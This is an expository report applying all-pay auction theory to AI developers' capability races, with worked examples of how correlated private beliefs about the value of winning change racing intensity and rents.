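# Racing intensity among AI developers with correlated private beliefs

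## Capability races as contests in which every entrant pays

In a capability race, AI developers spend on computing power, research staff and data to reach some level of performance before their rivals. They commit to chips and salaries before anyone can tell who will lead, and the developer that finishes second does not get its money back. Economists model such competitions as all-pay auctions. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, list patent competition, lobbying and arms races among the model's uses, and Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, add wars and investments that a firm cannot recover.

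Suppose two developers must each fix a budget now. Contest theory can be used to calculate exactly how much each will spend, but only once we specify what each knows about the other. Shared evidence affects that knowledge, and the two developers have read largely the same evidence because they follow the same benchmarks and forecasts and hire from each other.

### The contest

In an all-pay contest, each developer chooses an effort, an amount of resources it cannot recover, without seeing its rivals' choices. The developer with the highest effort wins the prize, and every developer loses what it put in. A developer that values the prize at v and puts in x ends with v − x if it wins and −x if it loses. If developers tie for the highest effort, one of them wins at random. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) states the same rules for bidders and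 bids. The model doesn't settle whether a losing developer's AI spending is really gone; chips, for example, keep some resale value.

A developer's rent is its expected gain from the contest, net of its effort. Racing intensity is the expected total effort of all developers. The prize's expected value to the winner equals racing intensity plus the developers' total rents. If rents are zero, total effort equals that expected value, a case known as full dissipation.

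A laboratory that outspends another by one per cent is not certain to lead, although the all-pay contest assumes that it is. Softer models give a developer with effort x, against a rival with effort y, a winning probability of xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), where r measures how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. A developer that doubles its rival's effort wins two times in three when r = 1, four times in five when r = 2, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when r = 10. As r grows, the model approaches the all-pay contest. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, cites a result by Alcalde and Dahm that makes the all-pay assumption less worrying. When two developers each know how much the other values winning, every contest with r of 2 or more has an equilibrium with the same average efforts as the all-pay contest.

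Before anyone spends, chance gives each developer a private signal that its rivals do not see. A developer's type is whatever it privately knows as a result. In Amann and Leininger's version, the type is the developer's own value for the prize. A strategy is a rule that assigns an effort to every possible type. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if no type of any developer could expect to do better with a different effort, given the odds of its rivals' types and the strategies those rivals follow. In such an equilibrium, a developer knows the correct odds of what its rivals will do but cannot foresee which efforts they will choose.

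### Four things to hold a private belief about

"Private beliefs" covers several different situations, and correlation does different work in each of them.

One of a developer's private beliefs is about the value of winning. A developer with a billion existing customers may expect to gain more from a lead than a developer with none. If this value is private in the strict sense, a developer that learned its rival's estimate would not revise its own. It would revise only its forecast of how hard the rival will compete, so correlation affects the race only through that forecast.

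Developers also differ in capability, meaning how much they must spend for each unit of performance. Suppose winning is worth W and each unit of performance costs β, so that a winner ends with W − βx. Dividing a payoff by a constant changes nobody's choices, so Baye and colleagues rewrite the payoff as W/β − x. A developer with half its rival's costs therefore behaves exactly like one with twice the value. If two laboratories have found the same training trick and neither knows that the other has it, their beliefs about capability are correlated, and the theory of correlated values applies unchanged. In the rewritten contest x measures performance, so one has to multiply it by β to get the amount spent.

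Whether the technology is feasible has the same answer for every developer, so a rival's signal would change a developer's own estimate of the prize. Winning would change that estimate too, since a developer that wins because its rivals held back may discover that they had good reason to. Correlated beliefs are also hard to avoid, because two developers who each have some real information about the same fact will tend to agree.

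The basic contest is least suited to beliefs about danger, because it assumes that a loser loses only its effort. If the system might cause a disaster, the loser could be harmed too, so a belief about danger changes the expected payoff from losing as well as from winning. Shared pessimism could therefore either slow the race or intensify it. A worried developer that expects its rival to be worried too expects that rival to slow down, which makes it safer for the developer to slow down but also easier for it to take the lead.

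### Correlation and affiliation

Beliefs are correlated when a developer can infer something about its rivals' signals from its own. A common cause is enough to produce this correlation. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, assume a state of the world that nobody observes. Given the state, each developer independently receives a high or a low signal, and high signals are more likely in better states. For example, suppose the state is good or bad with equal odds, and a developer receives a high signal nine times in ten in the good state and one time in ten in the bad one. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those for two developers with unrelated signals.

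| Signals of developers A and B | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| A high, B low | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A low, B high | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both low | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Chance that B is high if A is high | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In the right-hand column, each developer observes the same underlying state with its own errors. That alone raises the chance of an equally optimistic rival from 50 to 82 per cent, without any copying or communication between developers.

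Most theorems need a stronger condition, affiliation. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, write it as f(z ∨ z′) · f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) · f(z′), where z and z′ are any two lists of signals and f is the joint probability (or density) of a list. The list z ∨ z′ takes the higher of the two entries at each place, and z ∧ z′ takes the lower. If z = (high, low) and z′ = (low, high), the product of the probabilities of the two matched outcomes must be at least the product for the two mismatched ones. In the correlated column, the matched product is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.168, far above the mismatched product of 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.008. In the independent column, the two products are equal.

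With only two signal levels, affiliation is equivalent to nonnegative correlation. With three, it is a stronger condition. Suppose both developers have low signals 30 per cent of the time and both have high signals 30 per cent of the time, with the remaining 40 per cent split evenly among the four cases in which exactly one has a middling signal. The correlation is strongly positive, but two middling signals never occur together. A developer whose signal rises from low to middling should therefore think a middling rival less likely relative to a low one, which violates affiliation.

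### When both developers know the values

The simplest benchmark has no private information in it. Both developers value the prize at V, and both know this.

Neither developer can settle on a fixed effort in equilibrium. If one chose some x below V, the other would either spend slightly more and win, making x a loss, or spend nothing, making x more than was needed. If both spent V, each would win half the time and lose V/2 on average, so either would do better by spending nothing. Both must therefore randomize. Let G(x) be the probability that the rival spends less than x. A developer that spends x then expects G(x) · V − x, and it will randomize only over efforts that give the same expected payoff. Efforts close to zero almost never win, so that payoff is zero. Setting G(x) · V − x = 0 gives G(x) = x/V, the uniform distribution from 0 to V. Each developer spends V/2 on average, so expected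 total effort is V and rents are zero.

This is full dissipation, but only on average, since total effort in any one race can be anywhere from zero to 2V. Adding entrants does not change the average. With three developers there are many equilibria. In one, each developer exerts an average effort of V/3. In another, one developer stays out and the other two behave as above. Baye and colleagues prove that expected total effort is V in every equilibrium.

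Now let the values differ. Say the prize is worth 30 to the stronger developer and 15 to the weaker, and both know it.

The weaker developer will never spend more than 15, so the stronger never needs to either and can secure a gain of 30 − 15 = 15. The weaker gains nothing on average. It must therefore average zero from any effort it makes, so the stronger's cumulative distribution satisfies G₁(x) · 15 − x = 0, or G₁(x) = x/15. The stronger spreads its effort evenly from 0 to 15 and spends 7.5 on average. The stronger must average a gain of 15 from any effort it makes, so the weaker's cumulative distribution satisfies G₂(x) · 30 − x = 15, or G₂(x) = (15 + x)/30. Since G₂(0) = 1/2, the weaker developer spends nothing half the time and otherwise spreads its effort evenly from 0 to 15, for an overall average of 3.75.

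Total effort comes to 11.25. Two developers with values of 15 would have exerted 15, so doubling one developer's value cuts racing intensity by a quarter. The weaker developer gives up half the time because it expects to lose, and the stronger has no need to exert more effort than before. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, introduced this argument to explain why lobbyists spend so little compared with what is at stake. If a second laggard enters, making the values 30, 15 and 15, the theorem of Baye and colleagues implies that total effort still never exceeds 11.25, and it drops to about 10.9 if the two laggards follow the same strategy.

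The same numbers apply to a gap in capability, with the trap mentioned above. If the prize is worth 30 to both developers but one pays 2 per unit of performance and the other pays 1, total performance is again 11.25, while total spending is 7.5 + 2 × 3.75 = 15. With equal unit costs they would have spent 30, so the gap halves racing intensity when it is measured in dollars.

### When each developer knows only its own value

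In the second benchmark, the two developers' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each developer knows only its own.

In a monotone equilibrium, a developer's effort b(v) never falls as its value v rises. If the rival follows this rule, a developer with value v can act as if its value were w. It then exerts effort b(w) and wins whenever the rival's value is below w, which has probability w, so its expected payoff is v · w − b(w). Raising w slightly increases expected winnings at rate v and effort at rate b′(w), so the best w satisfies b′(w) = v. In equilibrium the best choice must be w = v, so b′(v) = v. Since a developer with value zero exerts no effort, b(v) = v²/2.

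With n developers the only change is the chance of winning, which becomes wⁿ⁻¹, because all n − 1 rivals must have values below w. The same step gives b′(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ⁻¹ and therefore

b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ.

Averaging over v and summing over the n developers gives expected total effort of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is also the expected second-highest value. Amann and Leininger show that this equality holds for two developers whatever value distribution they share. Krishna and Morgan derive the general rule, of which this one is a special case. The rule reflects the fact that a developer gives up each extra unit of effort for certain but gains from it only if the strongest rival is just ahead.

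Two developers spend 1/3 in total. Ten spend about 0.82, but very unevenly. A developer with a value of 0.5 spends 0.125 against one rival and less than a thousandth against nine, while a developer with a value of 0.9 spends about 0.41 against one rival and 0.31 against nine. In a crowded race with private values, most of the effort therefore comes from the few developers with the highest values. Murto and Välimäki find that, in the limit of very many contestants, only those with values close to the top make efforts noticeably above zero.

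When values are private, rents no longer vanish. A developer with value v wins with probability vⁿ⁻¹ and so earns vⁿ − b(v) = vⁿ/n. With two developers, the expected value of the prize to the winner is 2/3, half of which goes into effort and half into rents. With n developers, the rents' share is 1/n. Rents survive because a developer with a high value can imitate one with a lower value. With two developers, for example, one with a value of 0.8 could exert the same effort as one with a value of 0.6, namely 0.18, and win with probability 0.6. It would earn 0.30, whereas the developer it imitates earns 0.18. In equilibrium it must earn at least 0.30, and it earns 0.32. Its rival would compete harder against a value of 0.8 than against a value of 0.6, but cannot tell which it faces. When values are known, the rival can tell, and it adjusts its effort until developers with equal values earn nothing.

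In the known-value model, developers choose their budgets at random, which may seem a strange picture of corporate planning. The private-value model mostly avoids this problem, because small private differences are enough to make each developer unpredictable to the other. Amann and Leininger draw both values from a distribution in which the chance of a value below v is vᵏ. As k grows, nearly all values cluster near 1 and little private uncertainty remains. Each type still chooses one definite effort, but the distribution of effort its rival faces approaches the uniform distribution of the known-value contest. Expected total effort is 1/3 for k = 1, about 0.87 for k = 10 and about 0.985 for k = 100. Full dissipation therefore occurs only in the limit, and any private uncertainty of this kind leaves some rent.

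### Developers who start unequal

Amann and Leininger drop the earlier assumption that both developers draw their values from the same distribution, and prove that exactly one equilibrium exists for two developers. They match each type of developer A with the type of developer B that makes the same effort. The highest types of the two developers must match, since neither has any reason to exert more effort than it takes to beat the other's maximum, and a differential equation determines all the matches below them.

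In one example, the chance of a value below v is v⁵ for developer A and v² for developer B, so A tends to value the prize more. B spends nothing if its value is below 3/8, which happens 9 times in 64. At higher values, B spends more than A would at the same value, and with a value of 0.63 it spends as much as A does with a value of 0.8. The prize therefore sometimes goes to the developer that values it less. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) shows that the developer with the higher value is certain to win only if both values are drawn from the same distribution.

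Ding also replaces the differential equation with a formula that works for any pair of independent distributions, including ones that are not smooth. Q(p) is the value at rank p when a developer's possible values are ranked from lowest to highest, with p running from 0 to 1. A developer with value Q acts like one with a prize of 1 and a cost of 1/Q per unit of effort. S(p), the integral of 1/Q(t) from t = p to t = 1, adds up these costs for all types ranked above p. A type of one developer makes the same effort as a type of the other when their values of S are equal.

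We can check this with the known values of 30 and 15, for which the sums are (1 − p)/30 for the stronger developer and (1 − p)/15 for the weaker. The stronger developer's sum is never more than 1/30, while the weaker developer's exceeds 1/30 when p is below 1/2. The lower half of the weaker developer's ranks therefore has no counterpart, and the weaker developer spends nothing at those ranks, as before.

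The formula can be used to study how inequality affects racing intensity. Ding proves that if two developers start with the same distribution of values, weakening one of them lowers expected total effort, however large or small the change. Weakening a developer means that its value at every rank stays the same or falls. For example, if both developers have values between 0 and 1 and one has its range cut to between 0 and 1/2, expected total effort drops from 0.333 to 0.217.

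Strengthening one of two equal developers has opposite effects in the two benchmarks. With known values, it lowers total effort, from 15 to 11.25 in the example above. With private values that can be anything from zero upwards, Kirkegaard found that making one of the two slightly stronger leads both to exert more effort. Under his formulas, stretching one developer's range from 0–1 to 0–2 raises total effort from 0.333 to 0.433. The effect holds however little private uncertainty there is, so he called complete information a knife-edge.

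Ding explains the difference through two effects, with higher values encouraging effort and inequality discouraging it. Both effects reduce total effort when one developer weakens, but they oppose each other when one strengthens, and the outcome then depends on the lowest possible values. If values can be close to zero and the range has no gaps, the types that inequality drives out were exerting almost no effort, so for small changes their exit barely affects the total. If even the lowest value is well above zero, the types that drop out would have exerted substantial effort, and total effort may fall. For AI developers, the known-value result is therefore a fairly reasonable guide if no rival could privately consider the lead almost worthless.

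The result that weakening one developer reduces total effort holds only when the two start out equal. If one is already weaker, widening the gap can increase total effort. Ding gives an example in which one developer values the prize at 1 for certain, and the other values it at 1/6 half the time and at a higher amount otherwise. Lowering that higher amount from 1 to 0.6 weakens the weaker developer further but raises total effort from about 0.36 to about 0.37. The weaker developer exerts less effort, but the stronger one increases its effort by more, because it less often chooses the low effort levels that beat only a rival with a value of 1/6.

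Strength alone does not earn a developer a rent. Suppose one developer is known to value the prize at 2, while the other has a value between 0 and 1 that only it knows. The second developer spends nothing if its value is below about 0.61. Above that, it earns a rent that rises to about 0.21 at a value of 1. If its value is instead known to be 1, it is at least as strong as before in every case, but it earns no rent, because its rival knows its value and spends 0.5 on average instead of 0.36.

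All of these private-value results assume that the developers' values are independent. Ding's proof uses the fact that a developer faces the same distribution of rival effort whatever its own value, so a developer that values the prize at 0.9 and one that values it at 0.1 make the same forecast of their rival's effort. Developers who have read the same evidence make different forecasts, because each can infer something about its rival's belief from its own. In the right-hand column of the table, a developer with a high signal has an 82 per cent chance of facing an equally keen rival, so a signal that raises its estimate of the prize also raises the competition it expects.

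## How correlation changes effort when each developer has its own value for the prize

When values are positively correlated, a developer that finds it has a high value has more to gain from winning, but its rival probably has a high value too and will compete harder. Two developers that sell to the same customers are in this position, because whatever makes a lead worth more to one probably makes it worth more to the other. Rentschler and Turocy (2016), in *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case*, describe a similar case in which firms invest in research for a new industry that one of them will dominate. A firm with private evidence of strong demand can expect higher profits if it wins, but also tougher competition, because its competitor has probably seen similar evidence.

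In an ordinary auction, a bidder with a higher value bids more even if that value suggests its rivals are strong too, because only the winner pays. Chi and colleagues confirm that when bidders have either a high or a low signal, those with the high signal always outbid the others in the two standard sealed-bid auctions, however strong the affiliation. In an all-pay contest, a losing developer can't recover its effort, so any level of effort is less worthwhile when the rival is probably strong. If a higher value is a strong enough sign of a strong rival, a developer with that value may exert less effort than one with a lower value.

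### When a higher value still means more effort

Krishna and Morgan worked out how much effort developers exert when the good news outweighs the bad. Let x be a developer's own signal and y the highest signal among its rivals. The expected value of the prize to the developer given both signals is v(x, y), and the probability density of y given x is f(y|x). When values are private, a developer's signal is its value, so v(x, y) = x.

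Suppose the rivals' effort rises with their signals according to a rule b. The argument for independent values carries over: a developer that acts as if its signal were slightly higher than x raises its expected winnings at rate v(x, x)f(x|x) and its effort at rate b′(x), and in equilibrium the two rates must be equal. A developer with the lowest signal exerts no effort, and therefore

b(x) = ∫ v(t, t) f(t|t) dt,

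where t runs from the lowest signal up to x. With independent private values, this is the rule from the previous section. When values are private, correlation enters the formula only through f(t|t), which measures how likely a developer is to meet a rival about as strong as itself. Positive correlation tends to make such meetings more likely, and effort rises with them.

This derivation assumes that effort rises with the signal, and we still have to check that developers would want to follow the rule. A developer with signal x that acts as if it had signal z expects to earn

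∫ [v(x, y)f(y|x) − v(y, y)f(y|y)] dy,

where y runs from the lowest signal up to z. Krishna and Morgan prove that the rule is an equilibrium if v(x, y)f(y|x) increases in x for every y. The bracket is then positive for every y below x and negative for every y above it, so the developer does best to stop at z = x.

A higher x raises v(x, y), but it can also lower f(y|x), because a developer with a high signal is less likely to face a weak rival. The condition requires the first effect to outweigh the second. Krishna and Morgan summarise this as signals not being "too affiliated". With private values, when a developer's value rises by one per cent, the likelihood of any given rival value must fall by less than one per cent, if it falls at all. Independent values always satisfy the condition.

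Krishna and Morgan give an example with some correlation that passes the test. Two signals, x and y, lie between 0 and 1 and have a joint density proportional to 1 + xy, so their correlation is only about 0.05. If the signals are the developers' own values, the rule gives expected total effort of about 0.380, compared with 0.368 for independent values with the same individual distributions. The correlation therefore raises racing intensity by about 3 per cent.

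They also describe an example by Weber that fails. Half the time both signals are between 0 and 1, and the other half both are between 1 and 2. Within each range they are independent and uniform. Suppose again that the signals are private values. A developer with a value of 0.99 knows that its rival's value is below 1 and almost certainly below its own. It exerts effort of about 0.49 and earns about 0.49. A developer with a value of 1.01 would gain slightly more from winning, but it knows that its rival's value is between 1 and 2 and almost certainly higher than its own, so it exerts effort of about 0.01 and earns almost nothing.

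In Weber's example the two fields never mix, so each can be solved separately. But Krishna and Morgan point out that, in general, a differential equation cannot give the equilibrium once effort stops rising with the signal. Later authors made more progress by allowing only a limited number of signals.

### From many signals to two

Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations*, proves that a contest between two developers with finitely many possible signals has exactly one equilibrium, and his proof gives a procedure for computing it. The developers can differ and their signals need not be affiliated, but the result requires a counterpart of Krishna and Morgan's condition. For each rival type l, the product h(l|k)V(k, l) must increase with k, where h(l|k) is the probability that a developer of type k assigns to a rival of type l, and V(k, l) is the prize's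 value to that developer when it faces such a rival.

If the developers are alike, each type chooses its effort at random, uniformly over its own interval. The intervals lie end to end, starting at zero with the lowest type. Within its interval, a developer of type k gains from extra effort only by overtaking a rival of the same type. Moving from the bottom of the interval to the top therefore raises its expected winnings by h(k|k)V(k, k). The developer must be indifferent between the two ends, so the interval has that length. Adding up the lengths corresponds to integrating v(t, t)f(t|t).

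Chi and colleagues allow only a high and a low signal, which lets them find the equilibrium even when the bad news outweighs the good. In their notation, V_H(0) is the value of the prize to a developer with a high signal when no rival has a high signal, and p_H(0) is the probability that the developer assigns to that case. V_L(0) and p_L(0) are the same quantities for a developer with a low signal.

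Suppose that developers with high signals always exert more effort than those with low signals. A low-signal developer then spreads its effort evenly from zero up to some maximum. At zero it never wins and earns nothing, so it must also earn nothing at the maximum. The maximum beats every low-signal rival and no high-signal one, which is worth V_L(0)p_L(0), so the maximum effort equals that amount. A high-signal developer that chose the same effort would also win only if it had no high-signal rival. It would therefore earn

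V_H(0)p_H(0) − V_L(0)p_L(0).

If this difference is negative, the high-signal developer would rather exert no effort, so the assumed strategies are not an equilibrium. Chi and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is monotone exactly when the difference is zero or more, and that the difference is then the high-signal developer's rent. They also prove that there is only one equilibrium in which developers with the same signal follow the same strategy, whatever the sign of the difference.

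With private values, the condition for a monotone equilibrium, in which effort reliably rises with value, becomes v_H/v_L ≥ p_L(0)/p_H(0). The left side is how many times more the prize is worth to a high type than to a low type, and the right side is how many times more likely a low type is to face a low-type rival. In the correlated column of the earlier table of signals, a low-signal developer has a low-signal rival 82 per cent of the time and a high-signal developer has one 18 per cent of the time, so the right side is about 4.6. With signals this correlated, the high value would have to be at least about 4.6 times the low one to meet the condition.

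When the condition fails, the high type cannot stay above the low type's range, because the effort needed to get there outweighs the gain. It cannot always choose zero effort either, because a rival could then beat it with almost none. It therefore randomizes over a range that starts at zero, covers the low type's whole range and extends beyond it. The high type's rent is zero, because zero effort earns nothing and every effort it is willing to choose must earn the same. The low type earns nothing in either kind of equilibrium.

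Because the ranges overlap, the developer that values the prize less sometimes wins. When values are correlated, this can happen even between developers who are identical until they learn their values, whereas with independent private values it happened only between developers who started unequal.

When values are independent, private uncertainty always leaves the developers some rent. With enough correlation, they compete away all of it, even though neither knows the other's value. Very little correlation is enough if the possible values are close together. For example, if the high value is 10 per cent above the low one and the two are equally likely, rents vanish once the developers' values match 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the values were independent. Liu and Chen (2016), in *A symmetric two-player all-pay contest with correlated information*, also study a contest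 between two identical developers with correlated types.

### An example with values of 15 and 30

In this example, two developers each value the prize at 15 or 30, with equal odds. Each knows its own value and knows that, whichever it is, its rival has the same value with probability s. At s = 1/2 the values are independent, and at s = 1 each developer can infer its rival's value from its own. The calculation of total effort below is this report's own, based on Chi and colleagues' theorem.

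In a monotone equilibrium, the high type would earn 30(1 − s) − 15s = 30 − 45s. This is negative only when s is above 2/3, so the two cases are s from 1/2 to 2/3 and s above 2/3.

In the first case, the low type spreads its effort evenly from 0 to 15s and averages 7.5s. The high type starts at 15s. Extra effort now helps it only against another high type, which it meets with probability s, so its interval is 30s long. It spreads its effort from 15s to 45s and averages 30s. There are two developers and each has each value half the time, so expected total effort is simply the sum of the two averages:

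7.5s + 30s = 37.5s.

In the second case, both types use efforts from zero up to the low type's maximum. Let g_L and g_H be the probability that each type places on each unit of effort in this shared range. One more unit of effort must increase expected winnings by exactly one unit for both types, so

15[s·g_L + (1 − s)·g_H] = 1 for the low type, and

30[(1 − s)·g_L + s·g_H] = 1 for the high type.

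The solutions are g_L = (3s − 1)/(30(2s − 1)) and g_H = (3s − 2)/(30(2s − 1)). The low type chooses effort only in the shared range, so that range must have length 1/g_L. The low type's average effort is half that length, 15(2s − 1)/(3s − 1).

The high type's maximum effort wins for certain and leaves no rent, so it must be 30. The high type chooses an effort in the shared range with probability g_H/g_L = (3s − 2)/(3s − 1). With the remaining probability, 1/(3s − 1), it spreads its effort evenly between the top of the shared range and 30. An effort in this upper range is on average 15 higher than one in the shared range, so the high type's overall average is

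15(2s − 1)/(3s − 1) + 15/(3s − 1) = 30s/(3s − 1).

Adding the two types' averages gives expected total effort of

15(4s − 1)/(3s − 1).

The table shows results for five values of s. The prize's value to the winner and the rents are expected totals for the whole contest, and racing intensity is the difference between them.

| Chance s that values match | Average effort, value 15 | Average effort, value 30 | Prize's value to the winner | Rents | Racing intensity |
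|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.75 | 15.00 | 26.25 | 7.50 | 18.75 |
| 0.60 | 4.50 | 18.00 | 25.50 | 3.00 | 22.50 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | 5.00 | 20.00 | 25.00 | 0 | 25.00 |
| 0.82 | 6.58 | 16.85 | 23.42 | 0 | 23.42 |
| 1.00 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 22.50 | 0 | 22.50 |

Apart from rounding, the formulas match the predictions that Rentschler and Turocy (2015) computed in *Highly Competitive Contests* for a laboratory experiment with the same values. The predicted totals are 18.75, 19.50 and 23.43 when s is 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, respectively.

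Racing intensity rises by a third between s = 1/2 and s = 2/3 because correlation eliminates the rent a high type earns from being able to imitate a low type. When values are independent (s = 1/2), a high type could exert the low type's maximum effort of 7.5, win half the time and keep 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. At s = 2/3, low types meet each other more often and compete harder, which raises their maximum effort to 10. A high type exerting that effort would win only a third of the time, because it meets a low type less often. Its expected winnings would be 10, equal to its effort, leaving no rent.

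When s is above 2/3, rents are already zero, and racing intensity falls because the prize is worth less on average to the winner. Each developer still has a value of 30 half the time, but as s rises, the two high values occur together more often. The chance that at least one developer has a value of 30 falls from 3/4 when values are independent to 1/2 when they always match. The higher of the two values therefore averages 30 − 7.5s, which drops from 25 at s = 2/3 to 22.5 at s = 1.

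A smaller part of the fall comes from the developer with the lower value sometimes winning. At s = 0.82, a developer with a value of 15 beats one with a value of 30 in about 16 per cent of their meetings. These upsets lower the prize's expected value to the winner by 0.43, which is close to the largest reduction they cause at any s. As s rises further, upsets become more likely when developers with different values meet, but those meetings become less frequent.

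Effort uses up 71 per cent of the prize's value to the winner when values are independent, 88 per cent at s = 0.6 and all of it from s = 2/3 onwards. The fall is therefore not a sign that strong correlation calms the race.

More correlation always raises the low type's average effort, because a developer with a value of 15 becomes less likely to face a stronger rival. That effort doubles from 3.75 to 7.5. The high type's average effort rises from 15 to 20 and then returns to 15. At s = 0.82, the high type chooses an effort within the low type's range almost a third of the time.

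A comparison with an ordinary auction shows how much of this comes from making losers pay. With the same values, Chi and colleagues' formula for standard auctions gives an expected payment of 15 + 7.5s. This equals the all-pay total at s = 1/2 (18.75) and at s = 1 (22.5), but at s = 2/3 it is 20, compared with 25 in the all-pay contest. In an ordinary auction, a high type that faces a low one wins for a payment of 15, so it earns 15(1 − s) on average, which falls to zero only when the correlation is perfect. Chi and colleagues prove that with two contestants the all-pay total is never lower than the ordinary auction's, even when the developer with the lower value sometimes wins the all-pay contest.

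In this example, correlation changes average effort only because each developer knows how correlated the values are and uses its own value to judge what its rival's is likely to be. If both wrongly treated their values as independent, average effort would be 3.75 for a developer with a value of 15 and 15 for one with a value of 30, and expected total effort would stay at 18.75 for every s.

### When one developer's high value suggests a low one for its rival

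Values can also be negatively correlated, which in the example means that s is below 1/2. An exclusive deal with a large customer might make a lead worth more to the developer that signs it and less to the developer that does not.

A developer with a high value now has both a more valuable prize to win and a rival who probably has a low value, and racing intensity falls. Rentschler and Turocy show that Siegel's condition holds as long as s/(1 − s) is between v_L/v_H and v_H/v_L, which here means s between 1/3 and 2/3. The formula 37.5s therefore holds down to s = 1/3, where racing intensity is 12.5 and the high type's rent has grown to 15.

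If s is lower still, the ranges overlap again, for the opposite reason. A low type almost never meets another low type, so an effort that beats only low types is hardly worth making, and the low type sometimes competes with the high type instead. The same method as before gives racing intensity of 7.5(3 − 4s)/(2 − 3s), which falls to 11.25 at s = 0. Each developer then knows that its rival has the other value, so the result matches that of the known-value contest between developers with values of 30 and 15. The high type's rent stays at 15 throughout, so overlapping ranges do not imply full dissipation when the correlation is negative.

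### Effort can change while the winner stays the same

Between s = 1/3 and s = 2/3, correlation doubles racing intensity, from 12.5 to 25, but the developer with the higher value still always wins. *Monotone equilibrium of two-bidder all-pay auctions Redux* (Lu and Parreiras, 2017) proves a much more general version of this, in which the two developers may be unequal and their signals vary continuously and may be correlated. If the equilibrium is monotone, the winner for any given pair of signals depends on how values relate to signals and on the separate distribution of each developer's signal, but not on how the two signals are correlated.

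The reason lies in the way types match. Suppose that developer A with value x and developer B with value y exert the same effort. If A exerts slightly more, it overtakes B's types just above y, and its gain is x times the density of y given x. B's gain is y times the density of x given y. Each gain must equal the cost of the extra effort, so the two gains are equal. Both conditional densities contain the same joint density of x and y, which cancels and leaves

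dy/dx = y·f_A(x) / (x·f_B(y)),

where f_A and f_B are the densities of each developer's value taken alone. The correlation between the values has dropped out.

In Amann and Leininger's example from the previous section, solving the equation from the highest types downwards matches type x with type y = (3 + 5x⁴)/8. If the two values were correlated, these matches would all stay the same, provided that the equilibrium remained monotone. The effort at each match would change, because it depends on how often the matched types expect to meet.

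An outsider who looked only at which developer won could therefore miss the effect of moderate correlation entirely. For the same two values, the same developer leads with or without moderate correlation, though the developers may put in far more effort in one case than in the other. Correlation does make pairs of similar values more common, so it can still change how often each developer wins.

### More than two values

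Rentschler and Turocy study two identical developers with any finite number of types, without assuming Siegel's condition. They give a procedure that constructs every symmetric equilibrium in which each type spreads its effort evenly over one or more intervals, and prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

The procedure begins with groups of types that might all be willing to exert the same effort. A group qualifies if its members can spread their effort over an interval so that one more unit of effort gains each of them exactly one unit. The equations for g_L and g_H above apply this test to a group of two. It doesn't matter how high the interval lies, since the equations contain only gains, not levels.

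The next step is to work out which groups can occupy neighbouring intervals. If a type uses the upper of two neighbouring intervals but not the lower one, its payoff must rise with effort across the lower interval, since otherwise it would do at least as well by choosing a lower effort. Every equilibrium is a sequence of groups, from the highest effort down to zero, that satisfies these restrictions. For each sequence, the procedure solves for the interval lengths that make each type's probabilities add up to one. It then discards the sequences that would require a negative length or probability, or would leave some type with a negative payoff.

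In the example with values of 15 and 30, the only possible groups are the low type alone, the high type alone and both together. When s is between 1/3 and 2/3, the route goes from the high type alone to the low type alone. When s is above 2/3, it goes from the high type alone to both together, and when s is below 1/3, it goes from both together to the low type alone.

Siegel's condition allows only groups of one and leaves a single route. Without the condition, there can be many more. Rentschler and Turocy count 909,238 routes in an example with nine types and a prize worth the same to both developers.

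Some of the resulting equilibria have gaps. A developer of a given type may be willing to exert a low effort or a high one but nothing in between, where it would do worse. As its effort rises into the gap, it mostly overtakes types that it seldom faces, so the extra effort lowers its expected payoff. Further up, it overtakes types that it faces often, and its payoff recovers. The procedure requires the losses and gains across each gap to cancel exactly.

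In one private-value example, there are eight possible values, from 1/8 to 1 in equal steps. The state of the world determines two neighbouring values, and each developer independently receives one of them, so each knows that its rival's value is at most one step from its own. This contest has two equilibria with different patterns of effort, so the theory does not give a single prediction. When the developers' values differ, the developer with the lower value wins 15.5 per cent of the time in one equilibrium and 15.1 per cent in the other. The resulting loss is small in both equilibria, with the winner's expected value at about 98.4 per cent of what it would be if the developer with the higher value always won.

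In the same example, developers with the second, fourth, sixth and eighth lowest values earn rents, while those with the other four values earn none. Strong positive correlation therefore leads to full dissipation in the two-value case but not in general. A developer can also lose its rent when its value rises by one step, as in Weber's example.

Rentschler and Turocy take this further with an example in which the eight values, again from 1/8 to 1, are grouped in pairs. A developer has a 49 per cent chance of facing a rival with its own value, a 49 per cent chance of facing one with the other value in its pair, and a 2 per cent chance of facing one from another pair. Within a pair, the developer with the higher value always exerts more effort, but across pairs the order can reverse because developers in different pairs expect different rivals. A developer with a value of 7/8 never exerts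 as much effort as one with a value of 6/8 sometimes does, because the developer at 7/8 probably faces a rival with an equal or higher value, while the one at 6/8 probably faces a rival with an equal or lower value. The same reversal occurs between 5/8 and 4/8.

Siegel's condition can also fail when types are independent. Rentschler and Turocy give an example with three equally likely types, in which a player of each type cares most about beating a particular other type, as rival football fans might. This contest has infinitely many equilibria.

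The procedure relies on having only two developers. In that case, the gain from one more unit of effort depends on which types are active at that level of effort, not on the level itself, so spreading effort evenly works. With three or more developers, each must beat several rivals at once, so the gain also depends on the level of effort, and equilibria with evenly spread effort may not exist.

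## A prize worth the same to every developer, and races with more than two

Suppose leading in AI would bring the same profit to any developer, but nobody knows how large that profit is, so each developer has its own estimate of it. Auction theorists call this the mineral rights model, because firms bidding for drilling or mining land must each estimate the value of what is in the ground, which is about the same for all of them.

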